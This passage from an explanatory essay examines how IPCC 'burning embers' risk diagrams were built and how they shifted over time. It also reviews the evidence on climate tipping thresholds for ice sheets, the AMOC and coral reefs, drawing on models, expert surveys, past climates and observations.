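The estimates that converged did not necessarily become more accurate. An expert may change an estimate because a colleague has found a better study, or because being the outlier is uncomfortable. Anonymity reduces that discomfort, but experts still see the group's curve and may drift towards it. The written reasons let a later reader check whether an expert who changed an estimate cited new evidence.

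### Why a narrower range costs confidence

The land panel also had to decide how wide to make each transition. Suppose an expert thinks the middle of a transition most probably lies at 2°C, and describes the uncertainty as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4°C. The range from 1.5 to 2.5°C then has about a 79% chance of containing the true middle, and the range from 1.8 to 2.2°C only about 38%.

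The IPCC's confidence levels aren't probabilities like these, but they involve the same trade-off. A wide range is compatible with more studies than a narrow one, and more colleagues will accept it. The panel looked for the narrowest range in which it could still have high confidence. Narrowing the range further without lowering confidence requires better evidence or a clearer definition, such as the one for limits to adaptation. Unusually, the 2022 report gave two ranges for the same transition in the ember for aggregate impacts, with higher confidence in the wider one, as Marbaix and colleagues point out.

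Even a carefully chosen width is hard to interpret, because the same blur can stand for a gradual increase in risk or for uncertainty about a sudden one.

### The 2019 ocean report: scores in place of rounds

The special report on the ocean and the cryosphere (the frozen parts of the Earth) appeared in the same year. For its embers on sea-level rise, eight experts scored each component of the risk separately. They considered four kinds of low-lying coast: wealthy cities, large tropical farming deltas, towns on atoll islands, and Arctic communities. To keep the scores realistic, they based them on documented places, such as New York, Rotterdam and Shanghai for the cities, and Malé, South Tarawa and Fongafale for the atolls.

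They scored nine metrics for the present and for sea-level rises of 43, 84 and 110 centimetres by 2100. Flooding, erosion and salt water in the soil and groundwater added points, as did a high density of buildings and other assets and the decay of ecosystems that shield the coast. Four kinds of response subtracted points: engineered defences such as sea walls, restored ecosystems, relocation of people and assets, and measures against sinking land. They divided the possible totals, from 0 to 75, into nine levels of risk, from undetectable to extremely high.

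Each coast had two totals for every amount of sea-level rise. One was based on little more adaptation than today, and the other on a "maximum potential response", with almost no financial, social or political obstacles. The gap between the two bars is therefore closer to an upper limit on what adaptation could achieve than to a forecast.

The method makes it easy to see where a colour comes from. A critic who thinks the authors overrated sea walls can change that score and add up the points again, which nobody can do with a consensus reached in conversation. But adding points is a crude way to combine the parts of a risk, because severe flooding would add points even on an empty coast. The authors only scored inhabited coasts, so the problem may be small in practice, but a total of 40 still doesn't necessarily mean twice the risk of a total of 20. Zommers and colleagues accept that the link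 between the scores and actual risk needs further validation.

The two 2019 methods have fairly complementary strengths. The land panel recorded how individual judgements spread and shifted, but Zommers and colleagues think it could have stated its metrics more clearly. The ocean team had clear metrics but no repeated independent rounds, so it left less of a record of disagreement. Zommers and colleagues suggest that future panels score the components first and then hold anonymous rounds. They also want a moderator who is neither an author nor a panel member, and a protocol published in advance.

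Neither panel gave more weight to experts with a better record. A technique called the Classical Model does this by asking each expert questions whose answers the organisers already know, then weighting the expert's other judgements by the results. The technique is hard to apply to embers. Later measurements can check an estimate of sea level in 2050, but they can't establish the temperature at which a risk became high, because that also depends on what people count as severe. Organisers could at most test experts on the physical and biological facts behind the judgement.

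### How far the colours have moved

Most embers have moved down the axis since 2001, which means that later authors assigned the same level of risk to less warming. The largest overall shift came early. Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison in which the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in the assessment based on the 2007 report. The average conceals very different movements:

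| Ember | Movement |
|---|---|
| Large-scale singular events | Risk became high at about 5.5°C in the 2001 report and below 2°C in the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming |
| Unique and threatened systems | The transitions to moderate and to high risk stayed fairly stable over several reports |
| Distribution of impacts | The same two transitions stayed fairly stable |
| Extreme weather events | The transitions lay somewhat higher in 2014 than in the assessment based on the 2007 report |

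The ember for singular events moved down by more than three degrees, and successive reports gave specific reasons. The 2014 report relied mainly on new evidence that ice sheets had lost a great deal of mass during the last interglacial, a warm period before the most recent ice age, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. By 2018 there were also observations suggesting that the West Antarctic ice sheet was in the early stages of an instability, and findings on a slowdown of the AMOC. The 2022 range of 1.5–2.5°C is in much the same place, so the fall seems to have levelled off.

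The evidence for an ember can grow even when its transitions barely move. Between 2007 and 2014, researchers learned more about how warming and acidification together damage corals. This didn't shift the transitions for threatened systems much, but it gave more reason to trust them.

Small movements mean very little, particularly those that start from the broad bands of 2001. The 2001 report contained no table of values, and neither did its successors until 2018, so later researchers had to measure the colours on the printed figures. Marbaix and colleagues estimated the resulting error at about 0.1°C, far smaller than the experts' own uncertainty.

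### New science, new criteria or new people

The simplest explanation for the downward trend is that scientists found more evidence of harm at low levels of warming. Zommers and colleagues think that advances in research and a broader literature explain most of the difference between reports. This explanation is well supported for singular events, because the authors can name the findings that changed their judgement. It is also well supported for the assessment based on the 2007 report, for which authors had better information on vulnerable regions, especially in Africa, and on changes in extreme weather.

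The reviewers say that a full account of the trend's causes would need more analysis than they carried out, and that it is critical to make sure new science drives the changes, not differences in method or the authors' biases. But a summary by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, an Australian research centre where one of the reviewers works, presents the trend as directly related to better science and unrelated to method or bias, which the review doesn't establish.

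New criteria have clearly had some effect. The stricter rule that an ember turns yellow only when scientists can attribute impacts to climate change probably helped push the first transition for extreme weather upwards in 2014. Changed criteria are a poor explanation for the general downward trend, since the best-documented change would have moved the embers up. But that change concerns only the lowest transition. The definition of high risk also became more explicit in 2014, and nobody knows exactly how much of the 2001 diagram would have been red under the later wording.

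Changes in how scientists measure global temperature don't explain the shifts either. Marbaix and colleagues note that improved records would move the 2014 embers up by only 0.08°C, whereas several transitions moved by roughly 1°C between the 2014 and 2022 reports as authors responded to new evidence.

The change of authors is the hardest explanation to rule out. The big fall in the average came when seventeen of the nineteen authors were new to the chapter, and neither team had documented how it placed the transitions. A more cautious or more worried group could have moved the colours without any new evidence. But most transitions kept moving down, or at least didn't go back up, under later teams, which one would not expect if the shifts came from the panel members' temperaments. Giving the same studies to two separate panels would help settle the matter, because any difference between their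 embers would have to come from the people.

Part of the later fall may also have been a correction of excessive caution by early panels. Mahony, in the chapter *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, cites work by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, who looked at a range of IPCC projections and concluded that the organisation's need for consensus makes it "err on the side of least drama". The 2007 report, for example, left out the more extreme and very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Early panels may have placed the colours too high for similar reasons. The long slide in the ember for singular events, where the evidence was weakest at the start, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

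### All the embers together

Embers were difficult to compare until recently because their numbers were scattered across many reports and data files. The database by Marbaix and colleagues now holds all the IPCC embers since 2001. Almost 90% of them come from the assessment cycle that ended with the 2022–2023 reports, so the database covers recent judgement broadly but has little on how it has changed. The five reasons for concern are the only embers that authors have assessed repeatedly.

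For their main analysis, Marbaix and colleagues used 121 embers from that cycle, leaving out the reasons for concern and the cases that assume high adaptation. More than half of the risks had reached moderate by about 1°C of warming. At 1.5°C, about a third were at least halfway from moderate to high, and a little under a tenth were already halfway from high to very high. The median risk is moderate at 1.5°C. In the regional embers it reaches high at 2°C and very high at about 3.2°C, while in the global ones it reaches high at 2.3°C.

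These results are close to the separate embers for aggregate impacts and for the distribution of impacts, which a different group of authors made. Marbaix and colleagues treat the match as partly independent support, and add that some of it may be chance. I'd expect some agreement anyway, because all the panels worked in the same organisation at about the same time and read much of the same literature.

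Averaging embers requires converting their colours into numbers. Marbaix and colleagues use a risk index of 0 for undetectable, 1 for moderate, 2 for high and 3 for very high risk, with fractions for the transitions between levels. The index is linear, so a high risk counts twice as much as a moderate one, but the definitions of the levels give no basis for that ratio.

The method used to combine risk levels can change which region ranks as worse off. Suppose one region has two moderate risks and one very high risk, and another has one moderate risk and two high ones. On the linear index, where the levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, both regions average 1.67. If harm grows with the square of the index, so that the levels count as 0, 1, 4 and 9, the first region is worse off, averaging 3.67 against 3. If one takes the median, the second region is worse off, because its middle risk is high and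 the first region's is moderate.

The median depends only on the order of the levels, so a median of "high" stays "high" whether that level counts as 2 or 4. That is why Marbaix and colleagues rely on it for their main result. But the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst risks are. A region where one risk out of three is catastrophic can have the same median as a region where all three are mild.

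Embers in the index also can't rise above very high risk, a level that at least a tenth of them have reached by 2 to 2.5°C. Above about 3°C this limit holds the mean down, which could give the false impression that further warming matters less and less. The average also doesn't capture risks that make each other worse, unless the original panels had already taken this into account.

### Which risks have no ember

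The results depend as much on which embers are in the database as on how they are combined. The database contains 54 embers mainly about ecosystems and only six mainly about infrastructure. This imbalance reflects what chapter teams chose to draw and could find studies on, not the relative importance of ecosystems and infrastructure. The global set includes abyssal plains and deep-sea vents, where authors expect little severe harm, whereas most other chapter teams drew embers only for risks they had picked out as severe. To test whether the results depended on chapters with many embers, Marbaix and colleagues gave every chapter the same total weight. The curves were much the same, though this test can't correct for chapters with no embers.

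About half of the regional chapters of the 2022 report are in that position, for different reasons. The team for Central and South America had an ember diagram in its second draft but deleted it, telling reviewers that it had run into difficulties with the elicitation method. The team for the paper on mountains could estimate the level of some risks, but did not consider the evidence sufficient for embers. More formal methods may therefore leave the regions with the least research and the fewest people to run an elicitation without a diagram.

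The assessment of adaptation is also incomplete. Authors compared two or more levels of adaptation for only 29 risks, a little more than a quarter of the total. In those comparisons, high adaptation lowered the median risk to human systems at 2°C from high to moderate. However, they assessed many of the high-adaptation cases only up to 2 or 3°C, because the underlying scenarios assume that societies also cut emissions, which keeps warming from going higher. The benefits of adaptation at much higher temperatures therefore remain largely unassessed.

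Earlier assessments of heat and health show how much an ember can depend on what the panel considers. In 2018 authors drew a single bar that allowed only for adjustments people make without planning, and placed the risk between just above moderate and high for warming of 1.5–2.5°C. The 2022 report's three bars for heat ranged from moderate to very high, a spread that the single bar had mostly hidden.

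The database also shows where the experts were least sure. They gave about 40% of the transitions high or very high confidence and about 15% low confidence. Most of the low-confidence transitions were steps to very high risk, where harm lies further in the future and there are fewer studies. Marbaix and colleagues suggest that the focus on 1.5 and 2°C since the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, may have contributed to the low confidence. If so, the top of the chart is uncertain partly because governments and funders asked fewer questions about it.

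### The dispute over subjectivity

Government reviewers have objected to the embers from the start, for opposite reasons. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* recounts that in 2001 a reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence to judge what was dangerous came far too close to prescribing policy. Others thought the embers put the danger too far up the scale, and the German government worried that the harm appeared too far in the future. When the chapter came up again for the 2007 report, a US reviewer found it so value-laden that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with 2°C as a political target.

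Mahony argues that countries draw the line between science and politics in different places, and that the IPCC has to renegotiate it each time. He thinks the plan to chart the risks and leave governments to judge the danger doesn't work well in practice, because deciding where a column turns red already involves some judgement about which harms are serious. The colours add to the problem, since people associated red with danger long before the IPCC used it.

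At the 2014 plenary, a draft of the diagram included dotted lines at temperatures that matched policy targets. The British delegation, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all of them "so as to appear scientifically neutral". Removing the lines did not change the judgements that the colours represented.

Mahony and Hulme also criticise the diagram as opaque. They think it helps people consider when danger might begin, but is weak as a representation because an outsider can't follow the steps from the literature to the colour. This seems to me the more damaging of the two criticisms. Every assessment of "severe" harm involves values, and readers can allow for those if they know what they are, but not for steps that nobody wrote down.

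The researchers who made the diagrams have defended them in several ways. In 2009, Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the judgements were subjective, but considered them robust because they had passed three rounds of IPCC review and governments had approved them in the summaries. This is a rather weak defence of the diagram, because governments approved the words but turned down the figure. Their approval also shows only that they found the statements acceptable, not that another group of experts would have reached the same judgements.

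The change in method is a better answer. The land panel wrote down its reasons and held anonymous rounds, and the ocean authors published their scores, which directly addresses the complaint about opacity. The diagrams still contain value judgements, but readers can now find them. But when Marbaix and colleagues tried to add a short explanation to every transition in their database, they found that chapters differed widely in how much they had explained. For some transitions, the detailed reasoning may be unavailable to anyone without the panel's own records. They completed the descriptions for only some of the embers, and they ask future panels to write down their reasons when they choose the temperatures.

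## Models, past climates and observations: where tipping thresholds may lie

The ember for large-scale singular events puts ice sheets, ocean currents and forests in one column, so finding out when Greenland's ice might tip requires studies of individual tipping elements. Researchers who do these studies must first decide what counts as a tipping element, and most start from a definition that Timothy Lenton and colleagues published in 2008.

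In that definition, ρ stands for whatever controls the system, such as global warming, and F for the feature people care about, such as the volume of an ice sheet. There is a tipping point at ρ_crit if a small further step, δρ, makes a large difference to F after some time T:

|F(ρ_crit + δρ, T) − F(ρ_crit, T)| ≥ F̂

Here F̂ is the smallest difference that counts as a qualitative change. For the climate, δρ is about 0.2°C, which is no more than natural variability, and F̂ must be well above the system's ordinary fluctuations. The change may come immediately or much later, and it doesn't have to be permanent. The formula doesn't require any particular mechanism.

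Lenton and colleagues then narrowed the list to elements that matter for policy. An element must be at least about 1,000 kilometres across, decisions made this century must be able to push it past its threshold, and the change must show within about 1,000 years. People must also have a reason to care about it, because it affects how the whole Earth system works, because many people's welfare depends on it, or because it is valuable as a unique part of nature. A list of tipping elements therefore involves value judgements, as the embers do. An equally sharp threshold in a small lake, or in an ice sheet that will be safe until 2300, would not qualify.

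### What 43 scientists thought in 2006

Lenton's team had little data on most thresholds, so they also drew on a survey of experts. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reported the survey's probability estimates. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists completed an interactive computer questionnaire. They chose the events they felt able to comment on and rated their own expertise on each. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43.

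The study concentrates on five events, which the organisers defined by their end states:

- The AMOC reorganises, with no more convection in the Labrador Sea and at least 80% less deep water flowing over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland.
- Greenland becomes largely free of ice.
- West Antarctica becomes an archipelago.
- At least half of the Amazon rainforest turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland.
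- The Pacific shifts towards a lasting El Niño, the warm phase of a natural cycle in the tropical ocean.

An ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt, so the organisers asked whether a given path of warming up to 2200 would trigger the event, not when these end states would arrive. Triggering an event meant starting it or making its start inevitable. The three paths had warming of less than 2°C, 2–4°C and more than 4°C since 2000. Measured from pre-industrial temperatures, each figure is about 0.6°C higher.

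The experts gave a lower and an upper probability for each event instead of a single number. The two numbers can be read as prices for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the AMOC collapses. An expert whose range is 10–60% would buy the ticket for 10 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone with no idea would give 0–100%. Readers couldn't tell from a single figure of 35% whether the expert had good reasons for it or was guessing.

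The questionnaire worked up to numerical estimates in steps to discourage overconfidence. The experts first said whether they thought triggering or not triggering was more probable. They then ruled out the verbal labels, such as "likely", that didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave cautious bounds. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

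About a third of the experts' probability ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%. But these wide ranges don't mean that the experts considered the events remote. They gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for the lowest warming path, but in only 10% for the highest. With more than 4°C of further warming, a majority gave Greenland and the Amazon a lower bound of at least 50%.

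Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers of the most expert respondents on each event, and calculated the lowest probability of triggering at least one of the five:

| Warming since 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The last column allows for some experts being more reliable than others when nobody knows which. Suppose four experts give lower bounds of 0, 0, 20 and 60%. With equal weights, the average is 20%. If each weight can vary between zero and double the equal share, the lowest possible average is 0%, with all the weight on the first two experts. The figures of 16% and 56% in the paper's abstract therefore hold even if the more worried experts were the less reliable ones.

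These probabilities are also only lower bounds. The matching upper bounds were 100% or close to it, so the result for 2–4°C of warming is between 16% and near certainty. The press release from PIK, the Potsdam institute where Kriegler worked, reported this as a one-in-six chance that at least one element will tip. It also left out that the temperatures were relative to 2000. A reader would have got a lower and more exact estimate than the experts gave.

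Two biases could have pushed the answers upwards. Participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may have been more likely to take part, and being asked about a catastrophe can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues rely on the lower bounds partly for this reason, since an expert who doubted an event could answer zero. For 12 of the 20 possible pairs of events, most of the experts who answered thought one event would affect the probability of the other, and for seven of these pairs they expected it to make the other event more likely.

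The survey has remained influential. Lam and Majszak (2022) point out that most papers on climate tipping points rely on expert elicitation, and that they very often cite the 2008 paper or its 2009 companion. Papers that agree on which elements interact may therefore all be relying on the 2006 opinions of the same few dozen people.

### The 2022 review

The most widely used thresholds now come from Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. They tightened the definition of a tipping element by requiring that, beyond a certain level of warming, change in the element becomes self-perpetuating, so that it usually continues even if the warming stops. They also extended the time horizon from about 1,000 to about 10,000 years. This matters for the ice sheets because, on the paper's central estimates, Greenland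 and West Antarctica would each take more than 1,000 years to lose all their ice.

The review team collected everything published since 2008 on each candidate, from models, past climates and observations, and used it to judge a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for the threshold. They didn't use a formula to combine the evidence, and they describe the result as subjective expert judgement. They didn't hold anonymous rounds like those of the IPCC's land panel, and they wrote that a new elicitation was overdue.

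As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and at some point this feedback becomes strong enough to sustain the melting by itself. In one model, that point comes at 1.6°C of warming, with a range of 0.8–3.2°C. In two others, it comes at about 1.5°C and 2.7°C. Geological evidence suggests that the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. But a model that couples the ice sheet to the atmosphere showed no collapse threshold, and the IPCC concluded that there was limited evidence of irreversible loss below 3°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues argue that even in this model, some of the loss became irreversible once enough ice had gone, which corresponds to roughly 2–2.5°C of warming. They estimate the threshold at 1.5°C, with a range of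 0.8–3°C and high confidence.

"High confidence" seems generous here, because one of the models has no such threshold and in another it is more than a degree higher. The best estimate relies on the two models that agree with each other and with the geological record. A different team could reasonably have chosen 2°C from the same studies.

The final list has nine "core" elements, which affect the whole Earth system, and seven with mainly regional impacts. These six cover most of the range:

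| Tipping element | Threshold: best estimate (range) | Confidence in threshold | Time to tip: best estimate (range) | Confidence in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | High | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Medium |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | High | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | Medium |
| Low-latitude coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | High | 10 years | Medium |
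| Labrador Sea convection | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | High | 10 years (5–50) | High |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | Low | 100 years (50–200) | Low |
| AMOC | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | Low | 50 years (15–300) | Medium |

Convection in the Labrador Sea is the sinking of cold, dense water in one part of the North Atlantic. It is connected to the AMOC, but it can stop on its own and much faster than the AMOC can.

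Research since 2008 has not always narrowed the ranges. The estimated threshold for West Antarctica fell from 3.5–5.5°C to 1–3°C, so the old and new ranges don't overlap. The range for the AMOC more than tripled in width, from 3.5–5.5°C to 1.4–8°C. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) still cite the wider range as the current estimate in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. Researchers have learned a good deal about the AMOC since 2008, including that they had been too sure of where its threshold was.

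The amount of research on each element also varies, but not with how soon it might tip. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, a survey of 20,736 publications from 2000 to 2025, finds that researchers concentrated on Greenland and the AMOC. They paid much less attention to abrupt thaw of permafrost (permanently frozen ground) and to the part of the North Atlantic that includes the Labrador Sea, although both have low estimated thresholds. Relatively few publications dealt explicitly with abruptness, hysteresis or irreversibility, the reasons for treating these systems separately.

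### Why summer sea ice left the list

The sea ice that survives the Arctic summer was on the 2008 list, and it looks like an obvious tipping element. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting causes more warming and melting. The ice has also shrunk faster since the 1970s than earlier IPCC reports projected.

A self-reinforcing feedback doesn't always cause runaway change. Suppose warming melts 10 units of ice, the darker water absorbs enough heat to melt another 5, that leads to another 2.5, and so on. The total loss approaches 20 units. If each round produces a fraction g of the one before, the initial loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. The melting continues without further warming only when g reaches 1. Below that, the feedback makes the ice more sensitive to warming but doesn't create a threshold.

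Arctic summer sea ice appears to have no tipping threshold. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, but it also loses heat more readily, which counteracts the extra absorption. In both observations and models, the ice has shrunk linearly with cumulative emissions. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore moved it to their category of "threshold-free feedbacks". In the latest models they cite, the Arctic Ocean is occasionally free of ice in September above 1.5°C of warming, often above 2°C, and every year at around 3°C. If warming stopped at any of these stages, the loss would not continue by itself.

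Removing the ice from the list therefore doesn't make its loss less serious. People and animals that depend on it will lose it either way, but every tenth of a degree of warming avoided saves some of it. Winter sea ice remains on the list, with a best-estimate threshold of 6.3°C, because some models show it collapsing abruptly.

The review team also found too little evidence of a warming threshold for the Indian monsoon, which they now class as uncertain, and they consider El Niño an unlikely tipping element. El Niño was one of the five events in the 2009 survey, so the lower bounds of 16% and 56% include an event that may have no tipping point. These bounds can't simply be applied to the current list.

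### What the ranges mean as probabilities

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" once warming passes the minimum estimate of an element's threshold and "likely" once it passes the best estimate. Warming was 1.1°C at the time, which already put five elements in the "possible" range. Between 1.5 and 2°C, tipping becomes likely for six elements, including both ice sheets and the coral reefs.

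The ranges alone don't justify the word "likely". For Greenland, the best estimate of 1.5°C is much closer to the minimum of 0.8°C than to the maximum of 3°C. If the probability distribution is triangular, like the one for the AMOC in the theory section, the chance that the threshold is below 1.5°C is (1.5 − 0.8)/(3 − 0.8), or about 32%. A flat distribution gives the same figure. The corresponding chance for West Antarctica is 25%. An event called "likely" in this sense can therefore have a probability below 50%, whereas in IPCC reports the word means a probability of at least 66%.

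The chances rise quickly after that. At 2°C the same triangles give about 70% for Greenland and 67% for West Antarctica. The chance that at least one of them tips also depends on whether the two estimates could be wrong for the same reason. If the errors are independent, the chance that both thresholds are above 2°C is 0.30 × 0.33, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one is lower is about 90%. If the errors are completely correlated, that chance falls to about 70%. The true figure is probably in between, because both estimates draw on some of the same past warm periods. All these figures assume that the warming lasts, since the ice sheets could survive a short overshoot.

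*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* does this kind of calculation on a larger scale, with simulations. It defines tipping risk as the probability that at least one of four elements tips: the AMOC, the Amazon and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. For each temperature path, the researchers ran a simple model with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, tipping times and interactions, and calculated the share of runs in which at least one element tipped. With so many runs, the random error in that share is at most about one percentage point. But the estimate can't be more accurate than its input ranges. If the true AMOC threshold were outside 1.4–8°C, or if there were no such threshold, none of the runs would reflect that.

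### What climate models can and cannot show

Models are the only way to test what would happen to the AMOC at 3 or 4°C of warming, and most of them show a gradual decline. In the two generations of models that the 2022 review covers, the AMOC collapsed in only five runs, three of one model at 1.4–1.9°C and two of another at 2.2–2.5°C. The table's lower bound, 1.4°C, is the lowest temperature at which the AMOC collapsed in any of these runs.

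A threshold range is often the spread of the model runs in which tipping occurred, as with the 1.1–3.8°C range for the failure of Labrador Sea convection. For the winter ice of the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, the range is only 1.5–1.7°C, the narrowest on the list, but it rests on two models and has a low confidence rating. A narrow range can therefore reflect a lack of research. Ranges made this way tend to widen as research continues, because a new run can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but can't narrow the range.

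The agreement between models on a gradual decline may also be misleading. *Overlooked possibility of a collapsed Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation in warming climate* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2017) suggests that it could come from biases, shared by most models, that make the simulated AMOC too stable. The IPCC has also judged that models tend towards "unrealistic stability". Most models leave out the fresh water from Greenland's melting ice, which dilutes the salty surface water of the North Atlantic and makes it less likely to sink. Both faults lead models to understate the AMOC's vulnerability, but identifying them isn't enough to tell by how much.

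Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023) ran one of NASA's climate models ten times with the same emissions, taken from a middling scenario in which emissions neither fall quickly nor grow without limit. The runs differed only in their starting conditions, which gave each one different weather. *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* reports that after 400 simulated years the AMOC was working in eight runs and had shut down in two. The researchers added no extra fresh water. Random differences in how sea ice drifted and melted in the North Atlantic, together with local feedbacks, were enough to make the runs diverge. Romanou and colleagues describe this as the first such split in a model of the class that the IPCC uses for its projections.

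Ten runs are too few to give a reliable probability. If the runs are independent, two collapses in ten are compatible with a true chance anywhere between about 3 and 56%. The result is more useful as a warning that studies with fewer runs could miss a collapse. Modelling groups often run a scenario only a few times because each run takes a lot of computing time. If the chance of collapse were 20%, a group that made three runs would see no collapse about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and might report that the AMOC is stable in its model.

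A second large set of runs, with a different model and higher emissions, also shows the North Atlantic becoming less predictable, so the split may not be peculiar to the first model. In *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate*, the spread in sea-surface temperatures between runs more than doubles by the middle of this century, and the runs follow very different paths. These differences come from natural variability, so a better estimate of the threshold wouldn't remove them. The dispute in the next section is partly about whether it still makes sense to talk about a threshold temperature for such a system.

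### Evidence from past climates

Past warm periods show how real ice sheets responded to warming, including the effects of processes that models leave out. About 400,000 years ago, when the world was 1.1–2.1°C warmer than before industrialisation, the sea was 6–13 metres higher than today. Greenland and West Antarctica together hold roughly enough ice to explain this, so large parts of both must have melted. During a warm stretch of the Pliocene, about three million years ago, the world was 2.5–4°C warmer than before industrialisation and the sea was 5–25 metres higher than today. For the sea to reach the upper part of that range, East Antarctica must have lost some ice too. This is one reason Armstrong McKay and colleagues place the threshold for East Antarctica's low-lying basins at about 3°C.

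Because these periods lasted for thousands of years, they are good evidence of what an ice sheet eventually does at a given temperature, but not of what it does after a century. The uncertainties are also large. An estimate that sea level was 5 to 25 metres higher is compatible with very different amounts of Antarctic ice.

Hysteresis makes the record harder to use. Greenland's ice only grows to its full extent when the world is less than about 0.3–0.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, but existing ice can survive more warming than that. The temperature at which the ice sheet grew is therefore much too low an estimate of the threshold for its loss. The main part of the East Antarctic ice sheet should also be able to survive more warming than it formed under. It grew once carbon dioxide fell below about 650–1,000 parts per million, which corresponds to roughly 6–9°C of warming, and its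 total loss might require 8–10°C for a very long time. These ranges overlap, so the gap between the thresholds for growth and loss is unclear. No such loss has happened since the ice formed, so the best estimate of 7.5°C comes mostly from models.

The AMOC has switched between strong and weak states several times, which shows that abrupt change is possible but not at what temperature it would occur. Climate archives also record abrupt greening and drying of the Sahara in response to slow changes in the Earth's orbit. Many models can't reproduce the full extent of this greening and drying, which is a reason to distrust models that project only smooth change. But orbital changes alter where and when sunlight arrives, whereas greenhouse gases warm the whole planet, so a threshold for one doesn't easily translate into a threshold for the other.

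### Observations and the date of an AMOC collapse

Direct observation works best where scientists can see the mechanism. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes down towards the interior. If the edge of the grounded ice retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster and causes more retreat. At the time of the 2022 review, the edge at Thwaites Glacier was about 30 kilometres from a ridge in the rock and retreating by about 1 kilometre a year, a speed at which it would reach the ridge in roughly three decades. Some researchers think the glacier's eventual collapse is already inevitable, and the review could not rule out that West Antarctica and Greenland have both passed their thresholds.

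The AMOC is much harder to observe. Continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so researchers estimate its earlier strength from indirect records, mainly sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland. Some reconstructions suggest the circulation has weakened by about 15% over 50 years, but the IPCC has low confidence in the historical trends. In 2021 the physicist Niklas Boers reported early-warning signals in several indirect records, of the kind expected in theory when a system recovers more slowly from disturbances.

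In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the AMOC would collapse. They assumed that it is approaching a fold, measured how the variance and autocorrelation of sea-surface temperatures had changed since 1870, and extended the trend to the point where the AMOC would lose stability. They expected a collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continue as at present, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Study warns climate-driven collapse of critical ocean current system*. Their range was 2025 to 2095. The IPCC, relying mainly on models, considers a full collapse before 2100 unlikely.

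Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues, including Boers, argued in 2024 that this method cannot give reliable dates. They object that the extrapolation assumes the system will keep approaching a particular kind of threshold at a steady rate, and they doubt that temperatures in one patch of ocean represent the whole AMOC. Nineteenth-century ships also took far fewer readings than modern instruments do, and the methods for filling the gaps can themselves change the variance. When they repeated the calculation with different data and assumptions, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

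The fold model from the theory section shows why the dates are so sensitive. Close to the fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in nearly a straight line as the driver rises, so two measurements are enough to estimate where it reaches zero. Suppose the driver m rose steadily from 0.2 in 1975 to 0.3 in 2025. The true recovery rates in those years are 1.32 and 0.86, and a straight line through their squares reaches zero in about 2061. The driver would reach the real threshold, m = 0.385, in about 2067, so the method works well with perfect data.

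Suppose each measurement is wrong by 15%. The line then reaches zero in 2040 if the first is too high and the second too low, or in about 2195 if the errors are reversed. These modest errors turn a forecast that was accurate to within a few years into one that spans a century and a half. This system is also known to have a fold and a steadily rising driver, and no one has established either for the AMOC.

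Ben-Yami and colleagues criticise estimates of when the AMOC would collapse. Even if observations can't provide a date, they can still be consistent with an AMOC that is losing stability, as Boers found. The criticism also doesn't support the IPCC's judgement that a collapse is "unlikely", because that judgement depends on models that probably make the circulation too stable. For now, observations give reason for concern about the AMOC but hardly narrow the 1.4–8°C range for its tipping threshold.

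### Have coral reefs already tipped?

Some scientists claim that warm-water coral reefs, like parts of West Antarctica, have already crossed their threshold. When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that live in their tissue and feed them, which turns the corals white and often kills them. In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report*, which Lenton led, said that the world's warm-water reefs were passing their tipping point. Its central estimate for the threshold was 1.2°C, with a range of 1–1.5°C, down from the 2022 review's central estimate of 1.5°C. Global warming had reached about 1.4°C by then, and more than 80% of reefs had experienced dangerous heat during a worldwide bleaching event that began in 2023.

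Some coral scientists objected. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs were in decline, but pointed to growing evidence that corals can adapt to heat. He thought some reefs could remain viable even at 2°C of warming, and worried that people would give up on reefs if they heard the tipping point had passed.

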